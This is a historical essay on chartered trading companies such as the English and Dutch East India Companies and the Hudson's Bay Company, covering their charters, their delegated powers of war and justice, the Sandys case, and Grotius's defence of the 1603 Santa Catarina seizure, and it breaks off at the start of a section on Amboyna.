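# Chartered trading companies as precedents for private firms with sovereign-like power

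## What a chartered company was, and why states gave it powers of war and rule

A chartered company was a trading body that a monarch or legislature created by a written grant called a charter, which usually gave it a monopoly over trade with some part of the world. European governments issued charters of this kind from the mid-sixteenth century to the end of the nineteenth. Many companies did little except trade, but a handful also held what people now consider sovereign powers. They made war and peace, signed treaties, judged crimes, collected taxes and minted coins, while private investors owned them and sought a profit. Historians call such a body a company-state.

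Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, date the company-state to the early seventeenth century and treat it as a distinct institution, neither an ordinary business nor a branch of the home government. The most powerful company-state, the English East India Company, came to rule about a fifth of the world's population. Oddly, European rulers were giving these companies power overseas while centralizing it at home.

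### The companies and their owners

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company (EIC) on 31 December 1600. *The Government of India* (Ilbert, 1922), a constitutional history by a former law member of the Governor-General's council, describes each of the company's charters. The first charter incorporated the Earl of Cumberland and 215 knights, aldermen and burgesses, who elected a governor and twenty-four "committees" each year. Each committee was a single person, the forerunner of a company director. The promoters had raised £30,133 from 101 subscribers in 1599.

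At first these members funded individual voyages rather than owning a business together, and each subscriber took his share of what his voyage earned. After 1612 the members pooled their capital in a joint stock and shared its profits in proportion to what each had put in. Several such stocks ran side by side until Oliver Cromwell's charter of 1657 united them into one.

The Dutch East India Company (Verenigde Oostindische Compagnie, or VOC) began instead as a merger of competing companies. Merchants in Amsterdam, Zeeland and other ports had formed these companies for the Asian trade, and the States General, the assembly of the Dutch provinces, merged them on 20 March 1602. The preamble in Reynders (2009), *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company*, describes a union that the merchants reached after discussion. But *The Rise of the Company-State*, an online commentary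 on the founding documents, says that state officials engineered the company and compelled the merger. Seventeen directors governed it, eight from Amsterdam, four from Zeeland and the rest from the smaller ports. Any resident of the provinces could invest any amount.

Charles II created the Hudson's Bay Company (HBC) on 2 May 1670 for his cousin Prince Rupert and seventeen other courtiers, knights and merchants who had paid for an expedition in search of furs and a passage to the Pacific. A governor and a committee of seven ran it. Shareholders elected them every November, with one vote for each £100 of stock.

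### What the charters granted and what the states kept

Elizabeth's charter of 1600 gave the EIC few powers. The company received the sole English right to trade between the Cape of Good Hope and the Straits of Magellan, and it could make rules for its members and staff and enforce them with fines and imprisonment. Ilbert likens these rules to the by-laws of a town corporation. The table compares that charter with later ones, using Ilbert's digest for the EIC, Reynders's translation for the VOC, and the original text of the Hudson's Bay Company's 1670 charter.

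| | EIC, 1600 | VOC, 1602 | EIC, 1661 to 1683 | HBC, 1670 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of grant | 15 years, renewable | 21 years | No fixed end | Forever |
| Treaties and war | No clause | Agreements with princes in the name of the States General; forts and soldiers | Peace or war with non-Christian peoples; forts, soldiers, warships | Peace or war with non-Christian peoples; forts, soldiers, warships |
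| Justice | Rules for members and staff | Judicial officers at its settlements | Civil and criminal judgment over all who lived under the company | Civil and criminal judgment over all who lived under the company |
| What the state kept | Right to end the grant on two years' notice if the trade did not profit the realm | Oath of loyalty, approval of appointments, choice of new directors | Sovereign dominion; from 1683, the right to step in on war and peace | Allegiance and sovereign dominion |

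The VOC's powers came from one article of its charter, the thirty-fifth. It allowed the company, east of the Cape of Good Hope, to make agreements with rulers, build strongholds, keep armed forces, and appoint governors and judges. In English translation, at least, the article never mentions making war, although *The Rise of the Company-State* says it explicitly gave the company that power. Another clause sets out how to divide captured Spanish and Portuguese ships after an attack. How far the company could go on the offensive was therefore open to interpretation from the start.

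The EIC's powers grew gradually, mostly in response to practical problems. Crews on long voyages mutinied, so in 1615 James I let the company issue its own commissions for martial law at sea, provided that a jury gave the verdict in capital cases. Its employees ashore were disorderly too, and in 1623 he extended the arrangement to land. Charles II's charter of 1661 went further, adding the power to make war and peace and general jurisdiction. *Selected Documents on Eighteenth Century Anglo-Indian Legal History*, a collection of charters and cases, interprets the judicial clause as covering everyone in a settlement, including Indians. In 1669 the king gave the company the port and island of Bombay for a rent of £10 a year, and in 1677 he allowed it to mint rupees there for use as money in the East Indies but not in England.

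The war clause the Crown gave the HBC in 1670 closely follows the one it gave the EIC in 1661. The HBC's charter also made its members "true and absolute Lords and Proprietors" of all the territory around the bay's waters that no other Christian ruler's subjects already held, but it reserved the faith, allegiance and sovereign dominion due to the king. In return, the members owed him two elks and two black beavers whenever he visited.

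The two states kept different powers. The Dutch state kept some control over the company's personnel and information. Governors, judges and soldiers swore loyalty to the States General as well as to the company, and the company had to submit their appointments for ratification. When a director's seat fell vacant, the remaining directors proposed three names and the provincial government picked one. If the board of seventeen could not agree on an important question, the States General decided it. Fleet commanders had to report to the States General on their return.

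The English Crown relied on legal title. Company laws had to be reasonable and could not contradict English law. The king remained sovereign of whatever the company held, and the charter of 1683 added that he could take back the power over war and peace when he was "pleased to interpose". This was the stronger reservation on paper, but to use it the king had to know what the company was doing, and the English grants did little to keep him informed. The HBC could even keep the fines it levied without accounting to the Crown for them.

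Confining the English companies to war against non-Christians reduced the risk that a fight with a European rival would drag the king into a war he had not chosen. But the EIC's charter of 1686 loosened this limit by giving the company broader authority to defend its settlements against all aggressors, as Cavanagh (2017) notes in *Infidels in English Legal Thought*.

Rulers also accepted limits on their own power. The Dutch state could not use the VOC's ships, cannon or ammunition without the company's consent. Charles II promised the HBC that he would license nobody else to trade in its territory unless the company agreed.

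### Why rulers delegated

Delegation here means that a ruler grants some sovereign powers to another body, which uses them in his name or under his authority. The practice was old. Medieval towns and guilds had long governed themselves as corporations, and knights, clergy and merchants had organised much of Europe's earlier expansion without royal armies. Phillips and Sharman point out that the Spanish conquest of the Americas was largely the work of adventurers who armed and financed themselves under royal licence. The English and Dutch made such arrangements permanent and gave them to corporations.

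Money was the plainest reason. Early modern governments had little cash in reserve and often sold the right to collect taxes because they could not collect them themselves. England had no permanent public debt until 1694. Such governments could not build fleets for the Indian Ocean and wait years for the proceeds, but they could grant monopolies, which cost the treasury nothing upfront and gave merchants a reason to risk their own money.

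Asian trade also needed patient capital, which investors leave in place for years and through losses. Under the older method, a group of merchants financed a single voyage and divided the proceeds when the ship came home. If the ship sank or pepper was cheap that month, the venture was finished, and creditors could pursue everything its partners owned. A company with a standing fund could survive the loss of a ship, wait for prices to recover and keep a trading post open between voyages. The VOC's charter made investors wait ten years, until the company held a general audit, before they could withdraw their capital.

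Merchants also had to bear the cost of protection against pirates, local rulers and European competitors, who might rob them or shut them out. Unarmed merchants had to buy that protection from others. The companies kept their own soldiers and warships, which Phillips and Sharman argue was cheaper and more reliable, and which spared the ruler the expense. The same ships could also attack. An early governor-general of the VOC held that weapons should protect the trade and that the trade's profits should pay for the weapons, so neither could continue without the other.

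Ilbert, writing as a lawyer, gives a related defence of the monopoly. He argues that beyond European waters there were no settled diplomatic relations, and commercial competition meant fighting. A lone trader was too weak to defend himself and answered to nobody for the trouble he caused, and no western state could support more than one association strong enough to defend itself and answer for its conduct. Ilbert thinks the argument was sound in 1600 but obsolete long before Parliament acted.

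A company also gave a ruler some diplomatic distance. Elizabeth delayed the EIC's charter for fifteen months because she was negotiating peace with Spain and did not want to offend it. In Asia, company envoys could appear before local rulers as petitioners or vassals without lowering the English monarch's dignity, which royal ambassadors could not do.

### An order from London

Distance made direct command from Europe nearly impossible. A one-way passage between Europe and Asia took about five months, according to *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022), a research note drawing on the records of 16,740 EIC meetings.

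On 1 January the directors in London order their chief merchant at Surat, in western India, to buy cotton cloth at no more than a stated price. He opens the letter in early June. By then the Dutch are buying too, and the price has risen by half. He can obey and send the ship home half empty, exceed the limit, or buy pepper instead. He pays the higher price and writes to explain why. The directors read his letter in early November, ten months after they gave the order.

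The directors have no good way to check whether cloth really was expensive. Their employee may have bought some cheaply in March on his own account and sold it to the company in June. His colleagues know, but they may have done the same. If the directors decide to dismiss him, their letter arrives the following April, so he keeps his post for most of another year.

Economists call this a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you do, to serve your interests. Stricter orders do not solve it, because an agent who must always follow his instructions cannot respond when the market or the local ruler changes. The HBC's managers admitted in a letter to their men in North America that they were too far away in London to judge and "must Leave it to your discretion".

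So the companies tried to influence their agents' motives. The EIC let its servants hold shares and trade for themselves. The HBC used contracts, bonuses and promotion, and backed these up by searching supply ships and opening private letters. These measures didn't end corruption, and Phillips and Sharman claim only that the companies managed it better than the obvious alternative, the Portuguese crown's own administration in Asia, the Estado da India. The Estado's officials served three-year terms, had no stake in the crown's revenue and spent much of their time diverting it, which left the defences short of money when the VOC attacked.

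The chain of principals and agents extended past the directors to the ruler who had issued the charter. The ruler, especially in England, learned much of what he knew about Asia from the company he was supposed to supervise. Delegating power to a company solved the treasury's problem by adding another link to that chain.

### Competing explanations, and the companies that failed

Phillips and Sharman argue that company-states flourished because they raised long-term capital, paid for their own protection and managed distant agents better than loose partnerships or royal officials did. This argument about relative efficiency holds only while home governments are weak and the company's territory is small enough to pay for itself.

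A less flattering account, supported by plenty of evidence, is that rulers sold monopolies to raise money and merchants bought them for profit. The VOC paid the States General £25,000 for its licence. Charles I let Sir William Courten set up a rival to the EIC, despite its exclusive rights, after a gentleman of the royal bedchamber used his influence. Cromwell obtained £85,000 from the Dutch in compensation for the EIC's losses, then borrowed £59,000 of it for the state before the company's investors had agreed how to divide it. Ilbert sees that loan as the start of a policy of making the company lend to the government in return for its privileges.

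The historian Philip Stern objects to both accounts' framing. In passages from *The Company-State* (2011), reproduced in Whites Writing Whiteness' *The company-state and sovereignty*, he refuses to call the early EIC "semi-sovereign" or "quasi-governmental" because these words assume that a complete national state already existed for the company to resemble, when the English state was still forming. Stern treats the company as a body politic in its own right, with its own ideas about government and obligation. The directors sometimes wrote about it this way too. In 1689 they told their council at Bombay that revenue mattered as much as trade because it "must make us a nation in India".

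Several kings tried to copy the Dutch and English companies and failed, and their failures help test these explanations. Louis XIV's minister Jean-Baptiste Colbert set up a French East India Company in 1664 under the close control of royal officials. French kings promised investors in their companies a secure monopoly, control of management, safety of capital, limited liability and freely saleable shares, and they broke all of these promises. The shares became so unattractive that the crown let nobles buy them instead of paying fines. The Portuguese king raised capital for his Brazil Company by threatening converted Jews with the Inquisition if they did not invest. Shareholders had no say and received a single dividend before the company closed. A Danish company founded in 1616 had too little capital and no treaty-making authority comparable to the EIC's or the VOC's, and it soon depended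 on its king for nearly everything.

These cases fit poorly with the simplest version of the argument that rulers chartered companies because they needed money. The French and Portuguese kings badly wanted private money and had monopolies to offer, but few people would willingly buy them. A monopoly is worth paying for only if the buyer expects the ruler to honour it, a condition that refines the argument more than it refutes it. English rulers broke promises too, as Courten's licence shows, but the EIC survived that breach, while the French companies had to endure a series of them.

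Phillips and Sharman conclude that the failed companies lacked real delegation, and the evidence mostly supports them. But state involvement alone cannot have caused the failures. Dutch officials forced the VOC into existence, provincial governments chose its new directors, and the States General put its 25,000 pounds back into the first ten-year account, sharing profit and risk with the other investors. Ordinary VOC investors had no vote on who ran the company, but they did have a board of merchants and a written rule against the state taking the ships without permission. Directors who joined after the founding had to invest at least 500 or 1,000 Flemish pounds of their own, depending on their port.

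Merchant control did not guarantee success either. The Dutch West India Company, founded in 1621 on the VOC's model, spent more than its profits on fighting Portugal for Brazil and needed new capital by 1674. The failures are few, and the kings who caused them had other disadvantages too, so the comparison supports the efficiency argument but doesn't settle it. Stern's account is harder to test against these failures because it is more about what the companies were than why some of them prospered. It helps explain why a company that had been a government for decades might not see its powers as borrowed from the state.

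### Layered sovereignty and the Sandys case

In the early modern period, several bodies held sovereign powers over the same place without a clear ranking, an arrangement historians call layered sovereignty. Some theorists of the time believed, as people tend to assume today, that every territory has one final authority. The French jurist Jean Bodin argued in 1576 that a power a prince could share with his subjects was no mark of sovereignty, and Thomas Hobbes later called sovereignty indivisible. They were proposing a remedy for the disorder around them. Hugo Grotius, who worked as a lawyer for the VOC, described sovereignty as a unity but also allowed that a people might keep some powers and give others to a king.

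In 1687, for example, James II agreed that Madras should have a municipal corporation. Creating corporations was a Crown prerogative, and his cabinet council debated whether the town's charter should carry the king's great seal or the company's seal. It chose the company's, so the company, which itself existed by royal charter, issued the charter.

The EIC also had a superior in Asia, since it traded in Mughal territory under the emperor's written permission. Its directors could play one authority against another. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* recounts that they told their agents to take such permissions in the name of the company alone rather than the English nation, so that jurisdiction in Asia would belong to the company. It also argues that neither Crown nor Parliament could simply revoke the company's sovereign grants. This is right in the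 sense that revocation was possible but subject to conditions. James I's charter of 1609 was perpetual, but it allowed the Crown to end it on three years' notice with proof of injury to the nation.

An English court had to decide where the EIC's powers came from when the company took action against Thomas Sandys, an unlicensed trader, or "interloper" as the company called them. In 1682 it had the Admiralty stop his ship on the Thames. It then sued him in the Court of King's Bench for £1,000, alleging that his ship the *Expectation* had traded without permission at three Asian ports. Sandys did not deny that he meant to trade in the East, but said he had every right to because the monopoly was void.

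*The Argument of a Learned Counsel, upon an Action of the Case*, printed in 1696, records the case for Sandys. His lawyer conceded that the king could forbid a subject to leave the country, or close trade with a city in time of war or plague, but argued that this did not let him give the whole trade to one corporation forever when there was neither. He argued that Magna Carta and a series of medieval statutes kept the seas open to merchants, and that the courts had struck down Elizabeth's grant of a monopoly in playing cards even though its preamble also appealed to the public good. The defence also raised a constitutional objection, that such autonomy made the company "a sort of republic for the management of trade".

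The EIC replied that it, not the Crown, maintained the forts and diplomacy that made trade with Asia possible. It also pleaded that the peoples it dealt with were infidels and enemies of the Christian faith. This mattered in law because Sir Edward Coke, the leading judge two generations earlier, had taught that the English could trade with infidels only at the monarch's discretion, as Cavanagh explains. If the king alone could open that trade, he could open it to one company. Sandys's lawyer answered that a power to restrain subjects from going abroad applied to Spain as well as to India, so the same reasoning would let the king give away the trade of Christian countries too.

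In *The Argument of the Lord Chief Justice*, published in 1689, Lord Chief Justice Jeffreys found for the EIC and upheld its exclusive patent. But his reasoning gave the company less than it had asked for. The court held that the king had sole power over this trade, as he had over war and peace, and that he could end a trade by declaring war. The company won because its powers were the king's, so the forts it had paid for did not make it a sovereign.

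The monopoly itself remained in dispute. Parliament declared in 1693 that the Crown could not grant such privileges by prerogative, and some scholars hold that a later ruling on the Royal African Company reversed the Sandys decision. *Parting Companies*, a study of the monopolies after the revolution of 1688, disagrees about the effect because the companies went on suing interlopers, demanding costly bonds from them and using the customs courts.

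However, the court also observed, citing Grotius, that the company had possessed the trade for nearly a hundred years and that possession "will in time give a right". A right based on long possession does not obviously depend on the king who first made the grant. Two years after the case, the directors were already describing the sovereignty of Crown and Parliament as reaching no farther than England, Wales and the town of Berwick-upon-Tweed. After the conquest of Bengal, the company claimed to rule there in its own right.

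## The Santa Catarina seizure and Grotius's defence of company war, 1603-1615

In the Sandys case an English court traced the East India Company's powers to the king. About eighty years earlier Hugo Grotius, a young Dutch lawyer, had argued that a trading company could fight a just war without any ruler's permission. He was defending Jacob van Heemskerck, a Dutch captain who had captured the Portuguese merchant ship *Santa Catarina* off Singapore on 25 February 1603. His client was the VOC, which had gained a fortune from the capture and wanted Europe to accept the seizure as lawful.

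### The capture

Heemskerck had left for Asia to trade, with eight ships of the United Amsterdam Company, one of the firms that merged into the VOC while he was away. The directors had forbidden him to use force except in self-defence or to obtain reparation for damage (van Ittersum 2006, *Grotius on Prize and Booty*), and his commission from Maurice of Nassau, the Dutch commander, allowed force in the same two cases. Unlike James Lancaster, an English captain who had seized a Portuguese ship in the Strait of Malacca a few months earlier, Heemskerck had no privateering commission, a government licence to capture enemy merchant ships.

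The Dutch were in revolt against the king of Spain, who also ruled Portugal. Thirteen Spanish warships attacked the fleet soon after it passed the Canaries and killed several of the crew. In June 1602 Heemskerck's vice-admiral took a Portuguese frigate at Java, and letters on board revealed that the Portuguese at Macao had hanged seventeen Dutch sailors from another fleet. In a July letter to his directors, translated in the 2006 edition of Grotius's *Commentary on the Law of Prize and Booty*, Heemskerck wrote that he would have hanged his Portuguese prisoners in revenge if he had not feared for Dutch captives. He also longed to relieve the Spice Islands, where a Portuguese armada was attacking rulers who traded with the Dutch, but wrote, "I lack the authority and the means to do so".

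By December he had changed his mind about the authority. Business was poor because an earlier Dutch fleet had bought up the season's pepper at Patani, on the Gulf of Siam. Off the island of Tioman, he and three officers signed a resolution to attack the Portuguese wherever they could. They believed the Portuguese meant to drive the Dutch out of Asia. A heavy loss, they reasoned, would hold the Portuguese back and show local rulers that the Dutch did not fear Portugal. They also knew that richly laden ships from Macao would soon pass.

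Johor, a sultanate at the southern end of the Malay Peninsula, helped them find one. Its king was at war with the Portuguese in nearby Malacca. He sent Heemskerck a golden dagger and advised him to wait at the Johor River, because every carrack (a large Portuguese merchant ship) had to pass through the Strait of Singapore. Heemskerck suspected a trap, partly because the Dutch had captured a junk belonging to one of the king's subjects the year before. He stayed at Tioman so long that one carrack got past him. The morning after he reached the river, he found the *Santa Catarina* anchored in front of him.

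Heemskerck's two ships fired at the *Santa Catarina*'s sails all day, to stop her without ruining the cargo. According to Portuguese documents used in Borschberg's *The Santa Catarina Incident of 1603* (2004), the defence was feeble because of the crowd of merchants and women aboard. By evening the ship had suffered about seventy casualties and was drifting towards rocks. The captain surrendered ship and cargo in return for the lives of the roughly 750 survivors, and Heemskerck kept his word and sent them to Malacca.

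He loaded nearly 3,000 bales of silk onto his own two ships, along with sugar, camphor and aloes. Van Ittersum puts the proceeds of the 1604 Amsterdam auction at more than three million guilders, about £300,000. Borschberg puts them at about three and a half million guilders, equal to half the VOC's paid-in capital and more than double the capital of the English company.

Johor received a cargo of rice and a Dutch trading post. The Portuguese then retaliated against Johor by blockading its river, burning the town of Johor Lama in 1604 and besieging the capital the next year. The Dutch and Johor formalised their alliance in 1606 to take Malacca, according to BiblioAsia's *A Battle Captured in a Map*, but the joint attack failed. Three years later the VOC's home government agreed a truce with Spain. *The Johor-VOC Alliance and the Twelve Years' Truce* (Borschberg, 2009) describes how this news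 damaged politics and trade at the Johor court.

### The verdict in Amsterdam

The admiralty board in Amsterdam ruled on the prize on 9 September 1604. The claimants were the company, Heemskerck and the public lawyer of the province of Holland. The board posted notices three times, a fortnight apart, inviting anyone else with an interest to appear. Nobody did; the owners were enemy subjects on the other side of the world. The board heard only the claimants' side, declared the ship good prize and divided the proceeds among them.

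The board relied first on the commission, generously reading the permission to obtain reparation as covering injuries to Dutch trade in general. It also cited a 1599 edict in which the States General had declared all persons and goods under the Spanish king lawful prize, wherever they were. But in the same edict the States General had spoken of recovering their losses with warships and with ships "allowed by our order", and it was doubtful whether Heemskerck's ships qualified. Finally, the board appealed to natural law and the law of nations, without explaining what either required.

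As evidence, the board emphasized a letter to Heemskerck in which the Portuguese governor of Malacca conceded that he might justly keep his prize because he had captured it in a public war. The board did not mention that the governor was asking for the return of prisoners at the time, or that he denied Heemskerck had good reason to take revenge. The governor wrote that the official responsible for the Macao hangings was already in jail and would be executed.

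A week before the verdict, the provincial assembly of Holland had also dropped its claim to the cargo. Its auditors wanted the money for the province, but the assembly left all prizes from the East Indies to the States General and the admiralty as a matter of common defence. The state was thus adopting a battle that nobody in Europe had ordered, and the assembly noted with satisfaction that the merchants had hurt the enemy at no public expense.

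### Why the VOC wanted a book

The directors thought the verdict had settled the law, but they worried about how others saw the seizure. The VOC hoped the kings of France and England would still support the Dutch diplomatically, although both had made peace with Spain. The directors also wanted to remind the States General, tactfully, that it had practically ordered them in November 1603 to go on the offensive and could hardly disown them now.

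Jan ten Grootenhuys, the brother of a director, approached his friend Grotius, then twenty-one and little known, in September 1604. The company sent Grotius twelve sworn statements by Dutch merchants and sailors and three extracts from diaries, which Grootenhuys recommended as proofs of "perfidy, tyranny, and hostility suitable to your apology". The company expected a short, angry pamphlet. Grotius took two years and produced a Latin treatise of 163 folios, *De Jure Praedae*. Apart from one chapter, it stayed among his papers until the nineteenth century.

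### From self-defence to lawful prize

Grotius built the treatise from nine rules about where law comes from and thirteen laws that follow from them. The part of the argument that concerns private war runs like this:

1. By nature everyone may defend his life, keep what he has acquired, recover what others owe him and punish wrongdoing.
2. People set up courts because those who judged their own quarrels tended to go too far. Where there is a court, they must use it.
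3. Sometimes there is no court. Nobody may have jurisdiction, as on the open ocean, or the proper judge may be unable to act or find that people ignore him.
4. In such cases people are back where they stood before states existed, and each may enforce his own rights.
5. A private war is therefore just so far as legal remedies are lacking.
6. Whoever fights a just war may take enemy property to cover his losses and a fitting penalty, and the goods of subjects can answer for the wrongs of their state.
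7. The Portuguese had wronged Dutch merchants in Asia, where no court would call them to account. The company could therefore fight them and keep the *Santa Catarina*.

Most of this was familiar to lawyers, who had long accepted that a man might fight off a robber or seize a fleeing debtor's goods. The claim that private people could also punish was controversial, because most authorities reserved punishment for the state.

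Grotius gave two arguments that individuals have a natural right to punish wrongdoers. The first was that a state gets its powers from the people who form it, and nobody can hand over a power he never had, so individuals must have held the right to punish before states did. The second was that states punish foreigners, who never agreed to their laws, so the right must come from nature rather than civil law. His favourite example was Julius Caesar, who as a private citizen hunted down the pirates who had kidnapped him and crucified them when the Roman governor neglected to punish them.

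The argument about handing over powers is weaker than it looks, because people who act together can create things that none of them had alone, such as a company that outlives its members. The point about foreigners is harder to answer. A critic could say that a state punishing foreign criminals is only defending itself, but this does not explain why it may punish a foreigner who is no longer dangerous.

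### Whether a company needed a commission

If the argument from private war succeeds, Heemskerck did not need a commission to fight, nor did the VOC need its chartered right to keep soldiers and forts. Grotius accepted this and devoted chapter twelve to showing that the prize was lawful even if the war was private. In chapter thirteen he argued the alternative, that Heemskerck had acted for a sovereign Dutch state in a public war.

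Grotius had reason to want both arguments, because the public one depended on the Dutch Republic being a sovereign state, and few foreigners thought it was. Even in 1609, Henry IV of France remarked that his Dutch allies might be free but were certainly not sovereign. The private argument did not require sovereignty, but Grotius attached strict conditions to it. The avenger must have the scruples of a judge, keep the penalty in proportion to the wrong, and return to the courts as soon as he can. Grotius admitted that people who avenge their own injuries find such moderation difficult.

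Heemskerck's conduct fits these conditions badly. His officers resolved to do the Portuguese all the harm they could, and the admiralty board awarded the whole cargo without comparing its value with Dutch losses. The jailed official at Macao is also a problem for Grotius's case, because his ninth rule gives the wrongdoer's state the first chance to do justice. Grotius answered that nobody needs to demand redress from an enemy who has already begun a war. This answer depends heavily on whether the Portuguese were waging a general war on Dutch trade, and the evidence that they were came mostly from the company.

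Letting each side judge its own cause creates a further problem, because a Portuguese merchant who believed the Dutch had robbed him could claim the same right in the same waters. Borschberg reports an estimate that the VOC attacked and took between 150 and 200 vessels in its first two decades, and they belonged to many nations besides Portugal.

The VOC did not want to wage private war. In March 1606, as he was finishing the treatise, Grotius drafted a petition in which the directors told the States General that private merchants could hardly fight so powerful an enemy without subsidies. They complained that the States General had urged them to attack and promised two armed warships, then sent one vessel without rigging. They asked it to give up its fifth of all booty to fund a war chest. Grotius argued in the treatise that a company could make war on its own account, but in the petition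 he presented the VOC as carrying out the government's policy and wanting to be paid for it.

### How fairly Grotius told the story

Van Ittersum finds that Grotius followed the rules of Roman courtroom oratory, which let an advocate present only some of the facts, but did not deliberately distort the evidence he had. Grotius conceded that the Portuguese had never harmed Heemskerck, and relied on injuries to the company's other servants and to its Asian trading partners.

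Some of Grotius's evidence was strong because it came from a witness who was hostile to the Dutch and had no motive to invent it. In 1600 the Catholic bishop of Malacca wrote to the Spanish king that the Dutch were honest traders who had troubled nobody, and that Portuguese visitors at Aceh had plotted to burn two Dutch ships.

The Dutch were not always peaceful. In letters to his directors, Heemskerck mentioned the captured junk from Johor, the killing of two monks on the Portuguese frigate, and a raid in which Dutch sailors burned a settlement in Cochinchina after its ruler had killed some of their men. Grotius also claimed that the king of Johor was aboard Heemskerck's flagship during the battle, which would have meant that a sovereign ruler approved the seizure. According to Borschberg, other early accounts put the king's younger brother there instead. Heemskerck mentioned neither man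 when he described the day at length six months later.

### The free sea

Grotius published only the twelfth chapter, which appeared anonymously in March 1609 as *Mare Liberum*, "The Free Sea". Spain was negotiating a truce with the Dutch and wanted them out of the East Indies, so the VOC's directors in Zeeland asked him for a work that would strengthen their government's resolve and win over neighbouring princes. The pamphlet came out too late to affect the talks, which ended in a treaty on 9 April.

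Grotius began by claiming that all peoples have a natural right to sail to one another and trade. He argued that nobody can own the sea, because nobody can occupy it as they occupy land, and one ship's passage does not stop another from using it. A prince may at most protect and police it. Portugal could therefore exclude others only if it had a special title, and Grotius examined the possible titles in turn.

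The pope had divided the new sea routes between Spain and Portugal in the 1490s. Grotius argued that the pope had no authority over such worldly matters and could not take away rights that everyone held by nature. At best, in Grotius's view, the pope had settled a quarrel between two kings, and the settlement did not bind anyone else.

The Portuguese also relied on prescription, the rule that long possession can turn into ownership. Grotius answered that prescription belongs to the internal law of a state and does not apply between independent peoples. Possession since time immemorial counts only because it suggests an earlier grant, he argued, and no one had ever been able to grant the ocean. He also rejected claims based on custom, since no custom can override natural law. Because Grotius quoted much of this from Fernando Vázquez, a Spanish jurist who had dismissed the sea claims of Venice,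 Genoa, Portugal and Spain itself, the argument was harder to call Dutch propaganda.

The argument was still convenient for a company that held a monopoly. The VOC's charter shut every other Dutch merchant out of the trade, and Heemskerck complained that the men who had done the hunting did not deserve to be excluded. Grotius's system can justify excluding Dutch merchants, because citizens agree to be bound by their own state, but it gave the VOC no grounds for excluding the English.

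### The conferences of 1613 and 1615

In 1613 the English and Dutch governments met in London to discuss their companies' quarrels in the Spice Islands, and Grotius came as the VOC's chief negotiator. The English delegates quoted his own *Mare Liberum* against him, asking why the Dutch were keeping English ships away from the islands if trade was free to all by the law of nature.

Grotius replied that freedom to trade includes the freedom to make contracts. Rulers in the islands had promised to sell their spices only to the VOC in return for protection against the Portuguese, and he argued that they had to keep those promises. He added that the Dutch had paid for the war that opened the islands, and that the English were trying to benefit without sharing the expense. He made the same argument at The Hague in 1615. Neither meeting produced an agreement, and the companies' rivalry over spices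 later turned violent at Amboyna.

He had already taken this position in the winter of 1606, when he drafted a letter from the directors asking the sultan of Tidore, in the Moluccas, to prefer the VOC to all other buyers. In it, the directors complained of neighbours who wanted the trade but would not fight Spain.

The reply is consistent but incomplete. A person who is free to sell may promise to sell to only one buyer, and Grotius believed that people could even contract themselves into slavery. But a contract binds only those who make it. If a ruler broke his promise and sold cloves to an English captain, the VOC had a complaint against the ruler, but it is hard to see what right it had to stop the captain's ship. The Portuguese had agreements with Asian rulers too, and Grotius had not accepted those as grounds for closing the sea. It also matters how freely a small island state could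 refuse a company with a war fleet offshore.

### Freitas and Selden

Serafim de Freitas, a friar who taught law at Valladolid, published the most thorough Portuguese answer in 1625. In *De Justo Imperio Lusitanorum Asiatico* he argued that the pope could entrust missions in Asia to one king and keep others from disrupting them. He also held that Portugal had acquired a right over the sea routes through long use, even if it did not own the water. According to Borschberg, Grotius considered the book learned and worth a reply.

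John Selden, an English lawyer, made a different argument against Grotius in *Mare Clausum* ("The Closed Sea"), published in 1635. He gathered centuries of examples of rulers who had controlled nearby seas and charged for their use. He argued that natural law allowed the sea to be common but did not require it, so nations could change its status by practice and consent. He concluded that the English king owned the waters around Britain, where Dutch boats caught a great deal of herring. English officials thus wanted an open sea in Asia and a closed one at home, while the Dutch wanted roughly the opposite.

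Selden's attack damaged Grotius's argument more than Freitas's did, because Grotius had drawn an absolute distinction where there was only a difference of degree. A government can patrol a harbour mouth but not the Indian Ocean, and the case for common use weakens as the water narrows and the fish run out.

### An advocate or a theorist

Historians disagree about how far to separate Grotius's theory from his client, the Dutch East India Company. Richard Tuck, in *The Rights of War and Peace* (1999), treats Grotius as a founder of modern political thought. On Tuck's reading, Grotius gave individuals in the state of nature the same rights of self-defence and punishment that states have against one another, so that individuals and states could each serve as a model for the other.

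Edward Keene, in *Beyond the Anarchical Society* (2002), considers this theory of rights inseparable from Dutch colonialism. Van Ittersum also connects the two, and the subtitle of her *Profit and Principle* (2006) pairs natural rights theories with the rise of Dutch power in the East Indies. In her introduction to the treatise, she points out that Heemskerck, the directors and the admiralty board had put forward the main elements of the case before Grotius started. She still credits him with a revolution in natural law and calls him the first to conceive of rights as something individuals possess. If Brian Tierney is right to trace that idea to medieval church lawyers, her last claim is too strong. Borschberg places the treatise in the context of the politics of the Singapore Strait, but also stresses how much of it Grotius reused in *De Jure Belli ac Pacis* (1625), his major work on war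 and peace.

The evidence that Grotius acted as an advocate is very strong. He used the company's documents, drafted its petitions and letters, negotiated for it and told his brother-in-law in 1628 that the company ought to look after him in return. But an advocate who only wanted to please his client would have delivered the pamphlet. Grotius ignored the deadline and wrote general principles that others could use against the VOC, as the English did within four years of *Mare Liberum*. He probably believed the theory, but selected from his beliefs those that helped the company. His motives do not settle whether the theory is true, but they are a good reason to check the steps that favoured the company.

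Later lawyers kept some of those steps and dropped others. The freedom of the high seas survived, though states gained control of their coastal waters, a concession to Selden's side. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea bars states from claiming sovereignty over the high seas. The private right to make war did not survive. The European powers abolished privateering in 1856. Caesar punished pirates on his own authority, but under the 1982 convention only warships, military aircraft and other authorised government craft may capture them, though any state may seize them on the high seas and try them.

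## Amboyna, 1623: a quarrel between companies becomes a quarrel between states

In March 1623 VOC officials on Amboyna, a clove-growing island in what is now Indonesia, beheaded ten employees of the English East India Company for plotting to seize the Dutch fort. Nobody in Europe had ordered the executions, but the English and Dutch governments, then allies, argued about them for thirty years. The trouble began with the contracts that Grotius had defended at the conferences of 1613 and 1615, in which island rulers promised to sell their spices only to the VOC in return for its protection.

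### Protection for spices

The contracts fixed both the price and the buyer. World History Commons' *Treaties Between the VOC and the Spice Islands* reproduces one from May 1616 with leaders of the Banda Islands, the source of Europe's nutmeg. The leaders could not sell to the English, the French, the Javanese or anyone else. If an outsider obtained spices anyway, the leaders had to help recover them, by force if necessary.

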